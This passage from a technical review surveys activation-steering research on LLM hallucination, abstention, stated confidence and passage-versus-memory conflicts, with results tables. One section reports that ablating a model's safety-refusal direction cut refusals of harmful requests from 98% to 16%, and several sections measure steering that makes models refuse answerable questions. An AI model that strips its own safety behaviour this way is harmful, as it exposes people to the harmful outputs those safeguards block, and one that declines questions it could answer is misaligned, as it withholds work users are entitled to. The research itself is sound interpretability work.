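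Steering towards low confidence along *c*<sub>⊥</sub> made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The part of *p* at right angles to *c* also changed the abstention rate, so at least two separable directions influence the decision to abstain. The test covers 200 questions in one model. In Gemma 3 27B, *c* and *p* had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, too high to separate them usefully. The test also measures how often the model abstains, and a higher rate helps only if the extra abstentions replace wrong answers.

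### Recognising a familiar entity

A model may have no facts about the person or film in a question and answer anyway. In 2024, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for an internal signal of this using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*) *d*<sub>*j*</sub>.

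Here *d*<sub>*j*</sub> is the direction of feature *j*, *a*<sub>*j*</sub>(*x*) is its strength, which is usually zero, and *b* is a constant. Adding α*d*<sub>*j*</sub> to the activation strengthens the feature, so this is ordinary steering with a vector from a different source.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown entities, then kept the features that separated the groups best across all four types. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the best features were in the middle layers. One is active on names like "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan".

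Ferrando and colleagues then asked the chat version of this model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made it decline almost all of them, while strengthening the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals and made the model invent facts about a non-existent player. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the weights also greatly reduced refusals. The interventions were large, about twice the length of the activation, but the researchers used ten random features at the same strength as a control. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

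The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall. In later layers, certain attention heads retrieve facts from the position of the entity's name, and strengthening the feature reduces their attention to that position even when the model knows the entity. Strengthening the feature on every question would therefore suppress correct answers as well as guesses.

Results from later studies differ on how much control these signals give. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), subtracting a familiarity direction led a model to refuse questions about 42 well-known entities 97.6% of the time. Adding it reduced refusals of questions about unfamiliar entities to about 2%. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues amplified an SAE feature for unrecognised names in Gemma 2 2B by up to 50 times, but refusals did not change. The results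 may differ because this feature is in layer 22, after the fact-fetching heads that Ferrando and colleagues describe in layers 18 and 20.

A mistaken familiarity signal could cause hallucination. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, in which a model declines to answer by default, but features for known entities suppress the refusal. When those features activate wrongly, the model makes up an answer.

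A model can recognise a city and still get its population wrong, so familiarity does not guarantee a correct answer. Ferrando and colleagues therefore compared correct and incorrect answers to find a different feature, which predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found a similar limit when training models to refuse. A model trained to refuse one class of hallucinations, whose activations resemble one another, refused only 28% of a second class, whose activations depend on the subject of the question. Training on the second class itself raised this only to 33%.

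### Whether the passage contains the answer

When the prompt includes a document, the model can also check whether the answer is there. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) looked for a direction that separates answerable from unanswerable questions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. Their prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer. For each layer and each token between the question and the reply, they subtracted the mean activation for answerable questions from the mean for unanswerable ones.

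They then chose among these candidates by their effect on abstention, not by how well they separated the groups. They added each vector while the model processed a validation set and computed

ψ = average of log [*p*(un)/(1 − *p*(un))],

where *p*(un) is the probability that the reply begins with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The vector with the highest ψ became the unanswerability direction. To classify a new question, they projected its activation onto this direction and compared the result with a threshold.

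The test used four benchmarks, with 2,000 questions from each, half of them answerable. SQuAD 2.0 pairs Wikipedia passages with questions that look answerable, Natural Questions contains real users' questions, and MuSiQue requires combining several facts. RepLiQA uses documents that were written for the benchmark and are not on the web. The table gives F1 scores in percent, averaged over answerable and unanswerable questions. The direction and the probe, a classifier, come from the same benchmark as the test questions.

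| Benchmark | Llama: direction | Llama: classifier | Llama: prompt only | Gemma: direction | Gemma: classifier | Gemma: prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 85.9 | 80.3 |
| RepLiQA | 96.4 | 98.1 | 68.1 | 89.0 | 98.0 | 62.3 |
| Natural Questions | 78.6 | 81.4 | 75.1 | 80.6 | 83.2 | 80.8 |
| MuSiQue | 77.1 | 83.0 | 69.6 | 75.9 | 83.8 | 79.2 |

The classifier scored highest throughout, and in Gemma the prompt alone matched the direction on Natural Questions and beat it on MuSiQue. The direction's main advantage is that it transfers better to unfamiliar benchmarks, where the share of unanswerable questions it detected fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for the classifier. Resetting the threshold for each benchmark improved the direction's results further, but this requires labelled examples from that benchmark.

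The RepLiQA scores also suggest that this direction measures something other than familiarity. The model cannot have learned the contents of any of RepLiQA's documents in training, yet this is the dataset on which the direction best separates documents that answer the question from those that don't.

As a steering vector, however, it changes how often the models abstain on answerable and unanswerable questions alike. At α = 2, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. At α = −2, the rates were 19.4% and 2.0%. The selection rule partly explains this, because ψ favors vectors that make the models respond "unanswerable" to every validation question, including those that the passage answers.

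### Lacking knowledge and refusing harmful requests

Models often decline harmful requests in words similar to those they use to admit ignorance. If both kinds of refusal use one direction, steering a model to admit ignorance could make it reject harmless requests, and steering it to answer more questions could weaken its safety training. Three comparisons differ on whether the two kinds of refusal share a direction.

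In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has nearly orthogonal directions for refusing harmful requests and for abstaining when it lacks knowledge. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.049 across layers, with a maximum of 0.183. Ablating the safety direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%, while abstention for lack of knowledge rose from 82% to 88%, which was not statistically significant.

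In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a large overlap between the directions for knowledge refusals and safety refusals. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts on the same topic. In a typical set, one prompt might ask for a made-up person's phone number, another might ask for a real private individual's, and two similar prompts would be safe to answer. In six models, the two directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. The two directions differed most in the last layers.

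Itai and colleagues' result falls between these. They found one direction by swapping a real name for a fictional one within a prompt template, and a safety direction by swapping a harmful action for a harmless one. In Qwen3-4B, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.19 at the layers where each worked best. This overlap was modest, but it still affected the model's answers. After they subtracted the safety direction, the model stopped saying that it did not recall a fictional film character and invented an actress who had played her.

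The choice of examples probably explains much of the disagreement. Son and colleagues kept only sets in which all six models refused both prompts meant to trigger refusal and answered both controls, so their vectors include the difference between refusing and answering. Many of their unanswerable prompts concern sensitive matters such as personal data, which could also trigger a safety refusal. Itai and colleagues grouped questions by whether the entity was real, regardless of what the model replied. Steering worked better with vectors from their matched templates than with vectors from questions in unrelated datasets.

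### What each direction can fix

Steering along a stated-confidence direction can lower the ratings of a model that gives 90% confidence for every answer, but it doesn't correct the wrong answers. The verbal uncertainty feature of Ji and colleagues also concerns how the model expresses uncertainty. Choosing how much to steer on each question requires a separate estimate of accuracy. A correctness probe can supply that estimate, or pick out answers for a person to check, if its training questions resemble the ones in use. Even if the probe detects wrong answers accurately, adding its direction to the activations may not make the model abstain.

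A familiarity direction is best suited to questions about obscure or invented names. It may not help much with the coal-coke question, because a model can have learned many facts about coke but not its heating value. An unanswerability direction suits cases such as a user asking for the chief executive's name when the press release mentions only the firm's move to Bristol. It could also detect a distractor passage that gives the heating value of another fuel.

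None of these directions is designed to resolve the conflict between Leeds and Bristol. The press release contains the answer, so an unanswerability direction should register the question as answerable. Steering away from abstention would make the model more likely to answer, but it wouldn't favour Bristol over Leeds.

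## Steering a model away from confident wrong answers

When a model answers the coal-coke question with "28.0 million Btu", the remedy depends on whether it has learned the correct figure. If it has not, steering has to make it hedge or abstain on questions it would get wrong, without degrading its correct answers to others.

### Errors with and without the knowledge

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separate questions a model knows the answer to from those it doesn't by asking each one six times. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B trivia questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, without any documents. One answer used the most probable token at every step, and the other five came from random sampling. The researchers counted the model as knowing the answer if all six were right and as lacking the knowledge if all six were wrong. Fewer than 6% of questions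 fell in between. The models were wrong all six times on about 30% of TriviaQA and 60% to 64% of Natural Questions.

The researchers then changed the instructions and repeated the questions that each model could already answer correctly. Some instructions asked for accuracy, some imitated a hesitant user, and one described a weak student called Bob taking a hard test. The models now got 4% to 6% of these questions wrong on TriviaQA and 7% to 14% on Natural Questions. Llama, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

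Simhi and colleagues tested this classification by applying inference-time intervention to 48 attention heads, steering separately for each kind of error. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made when the model contained the relevant fact, but only 5% to 7% of those made when it lacked the fact. Steering adds no facts to the model, so the gap supports the classification. The few corrections in the second group suggest that a model sometimes contains a fact even when it gives six wrong answers.

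Steering is less encouraging as a remedy. It removed at most about a fifth of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, whereas returning the question to the original prompt removes all of them by definition. These errors are also a small share of all errors. Llama lacked the answer to 30.6% of TriviaQA questions, and under realistic prompts it missed about 5% of the 66% it knew, or 3.4% of all questions. If the questions it never got right stay wrong, nine in ten of its errors come from missing knowledge. At the measured correction rates, steering would fix about 2 of every 34 wrong answers, so most of the improvement has to come from hedging and abstention.

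### What abstention costs

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on 10. Steering then turns 12 of the wrong answers and 6 of the right ones into abstentions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Errors among answered questions | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 60 | 30 | 10 | 33% | 75% |
| After steering | 54 | 18 | 28 | 25% | 39% |
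| Same number of abstentions, chosen at random | 48 | 24 | 28 | 33% | 46% |

The guess rate is the same measure as AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate. It falls a lot even in the last row, where the extra abstentions are unrelated to whether the answer was right. The error rate among answered questions falls only if steering removes wrong answers more often than right ones, so it is the better test of whether steering is selective.

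In this example, steering prevents 12 wrong answers but also loses 6 correct ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a correct answer does good, which is probably true for medical advice but may not be for a pub quiz.

Changing how often a model abstains is fairly easy, but controlling which answers it withholds is harder. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) applied a published steering method to 400 questions about songs, films and other entities, and abstentions rose from 132 to 316.

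### Hedging when the model's answers disagree

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, decide how to steer a model by comparing two kinds of uncertainty. Verbal uncertainty is how much doubt the wording of an answer expresses. Semantic uncertainty is how much the model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. A model that gives a different answer each time and never hedges is probably guessing.

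To measure semantic uncertainty, the researchers sample ten answers and group those with the same meaning. If a share *p*<sub>*k*</sub> of the answers falls in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

*S* = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*k*</sub>.

Llama-3.1-8B gave ten replies when asked when McDonald's sold its millionth burger. In four it said it could not verify the date, in three it gave a date in the mid-1950s, and the other three each differed from all the rest. The entropy over these five groups is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.42. Dividing by the maximum for ten different answers, ln 10 = 2.30, gives an uncertainty of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

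Verbal uncertainty is 1 minus a score that a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, gives each answer for how decisive it sounds. In the scoring instructions, an answer that opens with "I think" gets 0.8 out of 1, and "I don't know" gets 0.

Ji and colleagues compute their steering vector as a difference in means. They prompt the model to hedge when it is unsure, then collect the questions it answers with very high verbal uncertainty (at least 0.9) and very low verbal uncertainty (at most 0.05). They average the last-token activations for each group of questions, subtract the low-uncertainty mean from the high-uncertainty mean, and scale the result to length 1, calling it the verbal uncertainty feature. From the middle layers onwards, the vectors from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA (a set of questions about people, places and works) point in similar directions. Adding the vector makes answers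 more hesitant, and subtracting it makes them more assertive.

The last step sets the steering strength for each question:

α = semantic uncertainty − verbal uncertainty,

with negative values set to zero and an upper limit chosen for each model. When a detector flags the answer as a likely hallucination, the method adds α times the vector at every token, in layers 15 to 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. A question that always produces the same answer gets no push, and neither does one on which the model already expresses as much doubt as its samples warrant.

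Increasing α first changes the wording of the answer, then removes the answer. When asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East, the unsteered model correctly named the Harlem River. With steering at α = 0.14 and α = 0.70, the model said it was uncertain but still named the river. At α = 1.4, it said it could not verify the name.

The table shows the results in percent, averaged over the three datasets. Confident errors are wrong answers with little or no hedging. The last column is calculated from the others.

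| Model | Confident errors | All errors | Correct | Refused | Errors among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 40.0 → 35.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 50.9 → 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 57.4 → 55.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 31.7 → 30.0 |

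Confident errors fell by about 30% on average, while correct answers fell by 0.8 to 2.1 per hundred questions. The method was selective, removing two to six wrong answers for every right one. But many wrong answers remained, with a hedge added. In Qwen, confident errors fell by 13.5 points and all errors by only 5.0, so most of the drop in confident errors came from added hedges. These help readers who notice them, but not programs that extract only the answer.

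Part of the reduction in confident errors doesn't depend on the vector's direction, because disturbing the model whenever its answers disagree apparently helps a little on its own. Ji and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by replacing the vector with random ones of the same strength, applied to the same questions. On TriviaQA, random vectors cut confident errors from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the real vector cut them to 19.0%. The real vector had a clearer advantage on the other two datasets. On Natural Questions, random vectors cut confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2%, and the real vector cut them to 26.2%. On PopQA, random vectors cut them from 33.7% to 28.8%, and the real vector cut them to 21.6%.

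Sampling ten answers to every question also takes a lot of compute. Linear probes can estimate both uncertainties from the question's last token, before the model writes anything. Ji and colleagues describe the results with probes as somewhat worse but comparable. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average rate of confident errors fell from 32.4% to 26.8% with probes (a relative cut of 17%) and to 22.3% with sampling (31%).

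Disagreement between samples is an imperfect sign that a model doesn't know the answer. Llama's sampled answers named the right winner of the 2013 Grand National, Auroras Encore, but gave different jockeys and finishing times. The grouping counted these as different answers, the entropy came to 1.83, and steering turned a correct answer into a refusal. The opposite failure occurs when the model repeats the same mistake across samples. When asked to divide a third by a half, it repeatedly computed 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6. The entropy was zero, so the method did not intervene.

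Consistent errors of this kind are common. Simhi and colleagues used token probabilities and semantic entropy to measure how certain models were when they gave wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer correctly. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9% to 43% of those errors had high certainty. Methods that abstain when certainty is low did well on hallucinations overall but much worse on these high-certainty errors. A probe trained on the model's activations did better on them, particularly when its training data included extra examples of confident errors.

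### Steering only when a probe predicts an error

A probe can therefore replace disagreement as the trigger. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers models that answer questions about images, warns that steering every input towards abstention by the same amount, with no trigger, may produce a general bias towards refusal. It instead scales the steering by how active the model's own abstention features are on the current input, so the steering can drop to zero when they are inactive.

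Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, derive the strength from a probe. Their method, MERA, trains a linear probe *w* to predict the model's error from an activation *h*, where the error is 1 minus the probability of the correct answer. It then looks for the smallest change to *h* that brings the predicted error down to a threshold τ. If *w* · *h* is already at or below τ, the change is zero. Otherwise the method adds α*w*, with

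α = (τ − *w* · *h*) / ‖*w*‖².

In an invented example, *w* = (0.3, 0.1) and *h* = (2, 1), so the predicted error is 0.7. If τ is 0.4, then α = (0.4 − 0.7)/0.1 = −3, and adding −3*w* moves the activation to (1.1, 0.7), where the predicted error is 0.4. An activation with a predicted error of 0.5 would move a third as far.

Reaching the threshold does not guarantee a better answer. The change lowers the probe's prediction by construction, whether or not it affects what the model writes. MERA therefore tries several thresholds on a separate set of labelled questions and measures the real change in accuracy. With *K* candidate thresholds and *N* questions, it accepts a threshold only if accuracy improves by more than

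√(ln(2*K*/δ) / (2*N*)).

Hedström and colleagues set δ to 0.01, which guarantees with 99% confidence that the improvement is real on questions of the same kind. If no threshold passes, the method does not steer the model. They call this abstention, although the model still answers.

The guarantee requires either a large effect or a lot of data. With ten candidate thresholds, accuracy on the calibration set has to rise by at least 6.2 points if there are 1,000 questions, and by at least 12.3 points if there are 250. Hedström and colleagues say the bound may be too conservative, and suggest choosing the threshold on half of the questions and checking it on the other half.

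In its original evaluation, MERA outperformed existing methods across several datasets and model families. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a competing adaptive method, tested MERA on toxic language instead of factual errors. MERA improved on inference-time intervention in every case, but in most settings it reduced the model's general knowledge more than the competing method did for the same reduction in toxicity.

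Medical questions have been a harder case. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), fixed steering with a correctness probe lowered accuracy by up to 4.6 points on 1,273 questions. Steering only when the probe predicted an error prevented the damage but did not improve accuracy. One reason is that the probe predicted an error at more than 93% of the tokens the model wrote while working toward its answer, so the method steered almost constantly. A stricter threshold reduced this to 61% of tokens, but accuracy still did not improve. The same kind of probe was useful for choosing which questions the model should answer. When the model answered only the 60% that the probe rated it most likely to get right, its accuracy rose by 14 points to 64%.

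### Correcting the confidence report

Steering may still correct a model's stated confidence when it can't correct the answer. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, on mathematics problems. For each problem, the models filled in a form with their reasoning, answer and a "yes" or "no" for whether they were confident. Qwen wrote "yes" on 97.5% of problems, so its stated confidence carried almost no information about whether an answer was correct.

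Their method acts on the fixed text between the answer and the confidence field, after the model has finished solving the problem. In Qwen, a probe at layer 18 estimates the probability *p* that a confident answer is wrong. If *p* is below 0.5, nothing changes. If it is higher, the method rescales the output *z* of each attention head in layers 19 to 22:

*z*′ = (1 + (*g* − 1)*p*) *z*.

Each head has its own learned number *g*, and *g* = 1 leaves the head unchanged. Training pushes the report towards "no" on wrong answers, penalises large losses of confidence on right ones, and keeps most *g* values close to 1.

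The result depends on where the method acts. At the last token before the report, it changed "yes" to "no" on 82.2% of Qwen's wrong answers and 10.8% of its right ones. When it acted on the five tokens before that one, the figures were 63.3% and 5.1%. Calibration error fell from 21.9 points to 11.7 in the first setting and to 9.2 in the second. If 100 confident answers contain 80 right and 20 wrong, the first setting would mark about 16 wrong and 9 right answers as doubtful, and the second would mark about 13 wrong and 4 right.

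Gemma was harder to correct. The last-token setting changed 52.5% of its wrong answers and 11.6% of its right ones. Steering at earlier tokens had little effect unless the researchers also restricted which parts of the text the later layers could attend to. The probe separated right from wrong answers less well in Gemma, which probably explains much of the difference.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary steering, with a difference-in-means vector pointing from wrong answers reported as confident to those reported as doubtful. It changed at most 0.5% of the wrong answers in either model. This baseline may have been too weak to be informative, because the vector had length 1 and the largest multiplier was 8, which can be small relative to the activation. Ji and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 responded less to vectors of length 1 than Llama or Mistral did, because its activations are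 longer.

As with Miao and Ungar's procedure for numerical ratings, an application could show the user the probe's estimate instead of changing the model's own report. Changing the report matters more when the model will later read it, for instance to decide whether to look something up.

### Steering towards higher confidence

On reasoning problems, the model may be able to work out the right answer, and low confidence along the way can signal that it is about to take a wrong step. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) therefore steer in the opposite direction, towards greater confidence in the token the model currently rates most likely.

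Their method, USteer, needs no contrasting examples. At each selected layer, it converts the activation *x* into next-token scores, as the model normally does only after its last layer, and finds the leading token *c*. It then measures how well the activation lines up with that token's output vector *w*<sub>*c*</sub>:

*g* = (*w*<sub>*c*</sub> · *z*)² / ‖*z*‖²,

where *z* is the activation after the model's usual rescaling. The gradient of *g* is the direction in which a small change to *x* raises this score fastest, and USteer takes one step of length α along it. The direction is new at every token and every layer.

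Liu and colleagues tested two small models on two benchmarks that require everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA) and two made up of math problems (GSM8K and AQuA). The table gives accuracy in percent, with inference-time intervention (ITI) for comparison.

| Test | Llama-3.2-1B | with ITI | with USteer | Qwen2.5-3B | with ITI | with USteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 50.9 | 54.5 | 54.1 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
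| StrategyQA | 58.5 | 59.4 | 63.3 | 68.6 | 68.1 | 70.7 |
| GSM8K | 34.2 | 35.6 | 36.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| AQuA | 37.8 | 37.8 | 39.4 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 55.1 |

USteer improved every score, but some of the gains are tiny. On AQuA, which has 254 questions, Llama got four more right and Qwen got one more. The researchers also tuned α for each dataset. Speed is a clearer advantage, since USteer raised Llama's time per token from 12.5 to only 12.8 milliseconds, while ITI raised it to 22.1.

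The gains came mostly from questions on which Llama's confidence was low. Across the four tests, accuracy rose by 14.4 points on the 5% of questions with the lowest confidence, by 6.7 points on the lowest quarter and by 2.6 points overall, which implies a gain of about 1.2 points on the other three-quarters. Liu and colleagues warn that the method may reinforce confident wrong answers. It does not check whether the leading token is right, so on the coal-coke question it would tend to push the model further towards "28.0".

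When the possible answers are known in advance, a correctness estimate can be used to choose among them without steering activations. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, trained a probe on multiple-choice questions to predict the gap between the probability the model gives an option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Adding the predicted gap to each option's probability raised accuracy by an average of 10% and halved calibration error in three models with about 7 billion parameters. On four benchmarks not used to train the probe, accuracy rose by an average of 14%. The method can't be applied directly to open questions, because it needs a list of candidate answers to score.

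### Training the effect into the weights

All of these methods require access to the model's activations every time it answers. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) remove that requirement with contrastive activation steering for amortized learning (CASAL), which trains one layer to produce the steered activations itself.

It starts by sampling ten answers to each training question. If at least seven are right, the question counts as known, and if at least seven are wrong, it counts as unknown. The researchers average the activations at the last token of the question for each group, giving *m*<sub>known</sub> and *m*<sub>unknown</sub> at a chosen layer. Each question then gets a target activation:

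*t* = *h* + α(*m*<sub>unknown</sub> − *m*<sub>known</sub>) for unknown questions,

*t* = *h* + α(*m*<sub>known</sub> − *m*<sub>unknown</sub>) for known questions.

Training adjusts part of that one layer to minimise the squared distance between its output and the target. The new weights then replace the old ones, so the model runs with no vector added. The layer has to learn to shift each question's activation in a direction that depends on that activation, which a fixed vector cannot do. This may explain why, in Yang and colleagues' comparison, ordinary contrastive activation addition gave a similar hallucination rate on unknown questions but lowered accuracy on known ones.

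CASAL also has drawbacks. The main test used TriviaQA questions sourced from Wikipedia for training and questions from the wider web for testing. The table compares CASAL with supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains on example answers, and with DPO and GRPO, which train on preferences or rewards. The PopQA figures are for a group of questions left out of training.

| Method | TriviaQA: wrong answers on unknown questions | TriviaQA: accuracy on known questions | PopQA: wrong answers on unknown questions | PopQA: accuracy on known questions |
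|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.7% | 95.8% | 74.4% | 91.1% |
| SFT | 35.4% | 90.3% | 24.0% | 85.7% |
| DPO | 33.8% | 88.1% | 24.9% | 84.0% |
| GRPO | 33.1% | 87.3% | 24.2% | 81.0% |
| CASAL | 32.4% | 90.1% | 23.4% | 84.3% |

The methods reduce wrong answers by similar amounts, and CASAL is about as accurate on known questions as supervised finetuning. CASAL's main advantage is efficiency. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800. It also used about a thirtieth of the computation per token of LoRA, a common finetuning method that reduces computation by training small added matrices. The model's general ability hardly changed, and it scored 68.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, both before and after training.

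The tradeoff depends on the mix of known and unknown questions. On TriviaQA, CASAL prevented about 18 wrong answers per 100 unknown questions and lost about 6 right answers per 100 known ones. If users ask twice as many known questions as unknown ones, CASAL loses 11 or 12 right answers for every 18 wrong answers it prevents. The test leaves out questions that the model gets right between four and six times in ten, which are the hardest to classify as known or unknown.

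The evidence that CASAL transfers to a new dataset is hard to interpret. After training on TriviaQA, the model gave wrong answers to 11.7% of unknown questions in EntityQA, down from a reported 50.7%. But the starting figures given for EntityQA are the same as those for TriviaQA, and the starting accuracy of 95.8% conflicts with the 88.6% that Yang and colleagues report for EntityQA elsewhere. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain. Yang and colleagues also applied CASAL to models of other designs. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts images, wrong answers to unknown questions about landmarks fell from 75.8% to 31.3%, with no loss of accuracy on known ones.

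Researchers at Anthropic also used steering vectors in training in their 2025 work on persona vectors. These are directions for character traits, and one of them is for hallucination. According to Yang and colleagues, persona vectors are used to steer finetuning away from an undesired trait, while CASAL trains activations towards a desired target.

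## Steering the choice between a supplied passage and memory

When the press release is in the prompt, the model should answer "Bristol", not "Leeds". To measure how often a model follows a passage instead of its memory, researchers need many passages that contradict what the model has learned. They usually create these by changing a fact in a true passage.

### Swapping a fact in the passage

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) take questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number, each paired with a passage that contains the answer. They replace every occurrence of the answer in the passage with another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For example, for a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, they change "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the American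 declaration of war in April 1917. A model that answers "Taiwan" has used the passage, and one that answers "Germany" has used its memory. They count only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage.

The test gives two figures. The context-following rate is the share of replies with the passage's answer, and the memory rate is the share with the original answer. They usually add up to less than 100%, because some replies contain neither. Longpre and colleagues combine the two in a memorisation ratio,

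*M* = memory rate / (memory rate + context-following rate).

If 60 of 100 replies follow the passage, 20 repeat the original answer and 20 contain neither, *M* is 25%.

The swapped passages do not always make sense. Longpre and colleagues read a sample and judged 84% of the new answers grammatical in their passage, compared with 98% for unaltered passages. They picked out the intended answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the unaltered ones. Even a careful reader who accepted everything in the passage would therefore score well below 100%.

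NQ-Swap was made by applying this method to Natural Questions. It has about 4,000 examples, according to *AdaCAD* (2024), which uses it to test a decoding method.

Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built a second benchmark, ConFiQA, around popular Wikipedia entities, so that models would remember the true facts well. GPT-4 wrote a description of each entity that included a true fact, and the researchers then replaced that fact with a false one. ConFiQA has three subsets of 6,000 questions each:

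- QA questions need one fact, which the passage gets wrong.
- MR (multi-hop reasoning) questions need a chain of two to four facts, one of them false.
- MC (multi-conflicts) questions need a similar chain in which every fact is false.

One MC question asks for the head of state of the country where the footballer Bobby Moore holds citizenship. The passage states that Moore is an American citizen and that Željko Komšić is the president of the United States. The context-following answer, Komšić, counts as correct, and a model has to use both false statements to reach it. The memory answer is Charles III.

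ConFiQA counts a reply as following the context only if it contains the passage's answer, does not reject it and does not mention the original answer. On the QA subset, Llama-2-7B followed the context in 61.5% of cases, Llama-3-8B in 35.8% and GPT-4o in 12.1%. Bi and colleagues suggest that more advanced models are more confident in their memory. Longpre and colleagues had found a similar trend with size in T5, an older family of models. The memorisation ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

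### One direction for both answers

Documents can be wrong, so it is useful to steer a model towards its memory as well as towards the passage. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for one direction that does both. Their prompts contain a false statement such as "Paris is in England", a question such as "Where is Paris?", and an instruction either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. The right answer is France under the first instruction and England under the second. They measure pair accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right under both instructions, so a model that always copies the passage scores zero.

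Minder and colleagues first finetuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples of this task, which gave it a pair accuracy of 95% when the prompt included the instruction. To find the layers that process the instruction, they ran two prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied the output of the attention heads at the last token from one run into the other. Copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction, but the passage's answer remained improbable until after layer 24. They infer that the earlier layers record which source to use and that later layers fetch the answer from it.

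The next step was to find a single direction that carries this choice. At layer 16, they trained a vector *u* of length 1 while keeping the model's weights fixed. Let *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> be the activations for the two prompts in a pair. The procedure replaces the component of *h*<sub>1</sub> along *u* with that of *h*<sub>2</sub>:

*h*<sub>1</sub>′ = *h*<sub>1</sub> − (*u* · *h*<sub>1</sub>)*u* + (*u* · *h*<sub>2</sub>)*u*.

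Training adjusts *u* until this replacement makes the model give the answer the other instruction calls for. Both prompts contain the same passage and question, so *u* cannot simply encode the prompt's length or the presence of a document.

To steer a new prompt with no instruction in it, the researchers set the component to a fixed value *c*:

*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *cu*,

with *c* = 6 for the passage and *c* = −6 for memory. If two activations have components of 2 and −5, setting *c* to 6 moves the first by 4 and the second by 11, and both end up at 6. Adding the same vector to both would leave them 7 apart.

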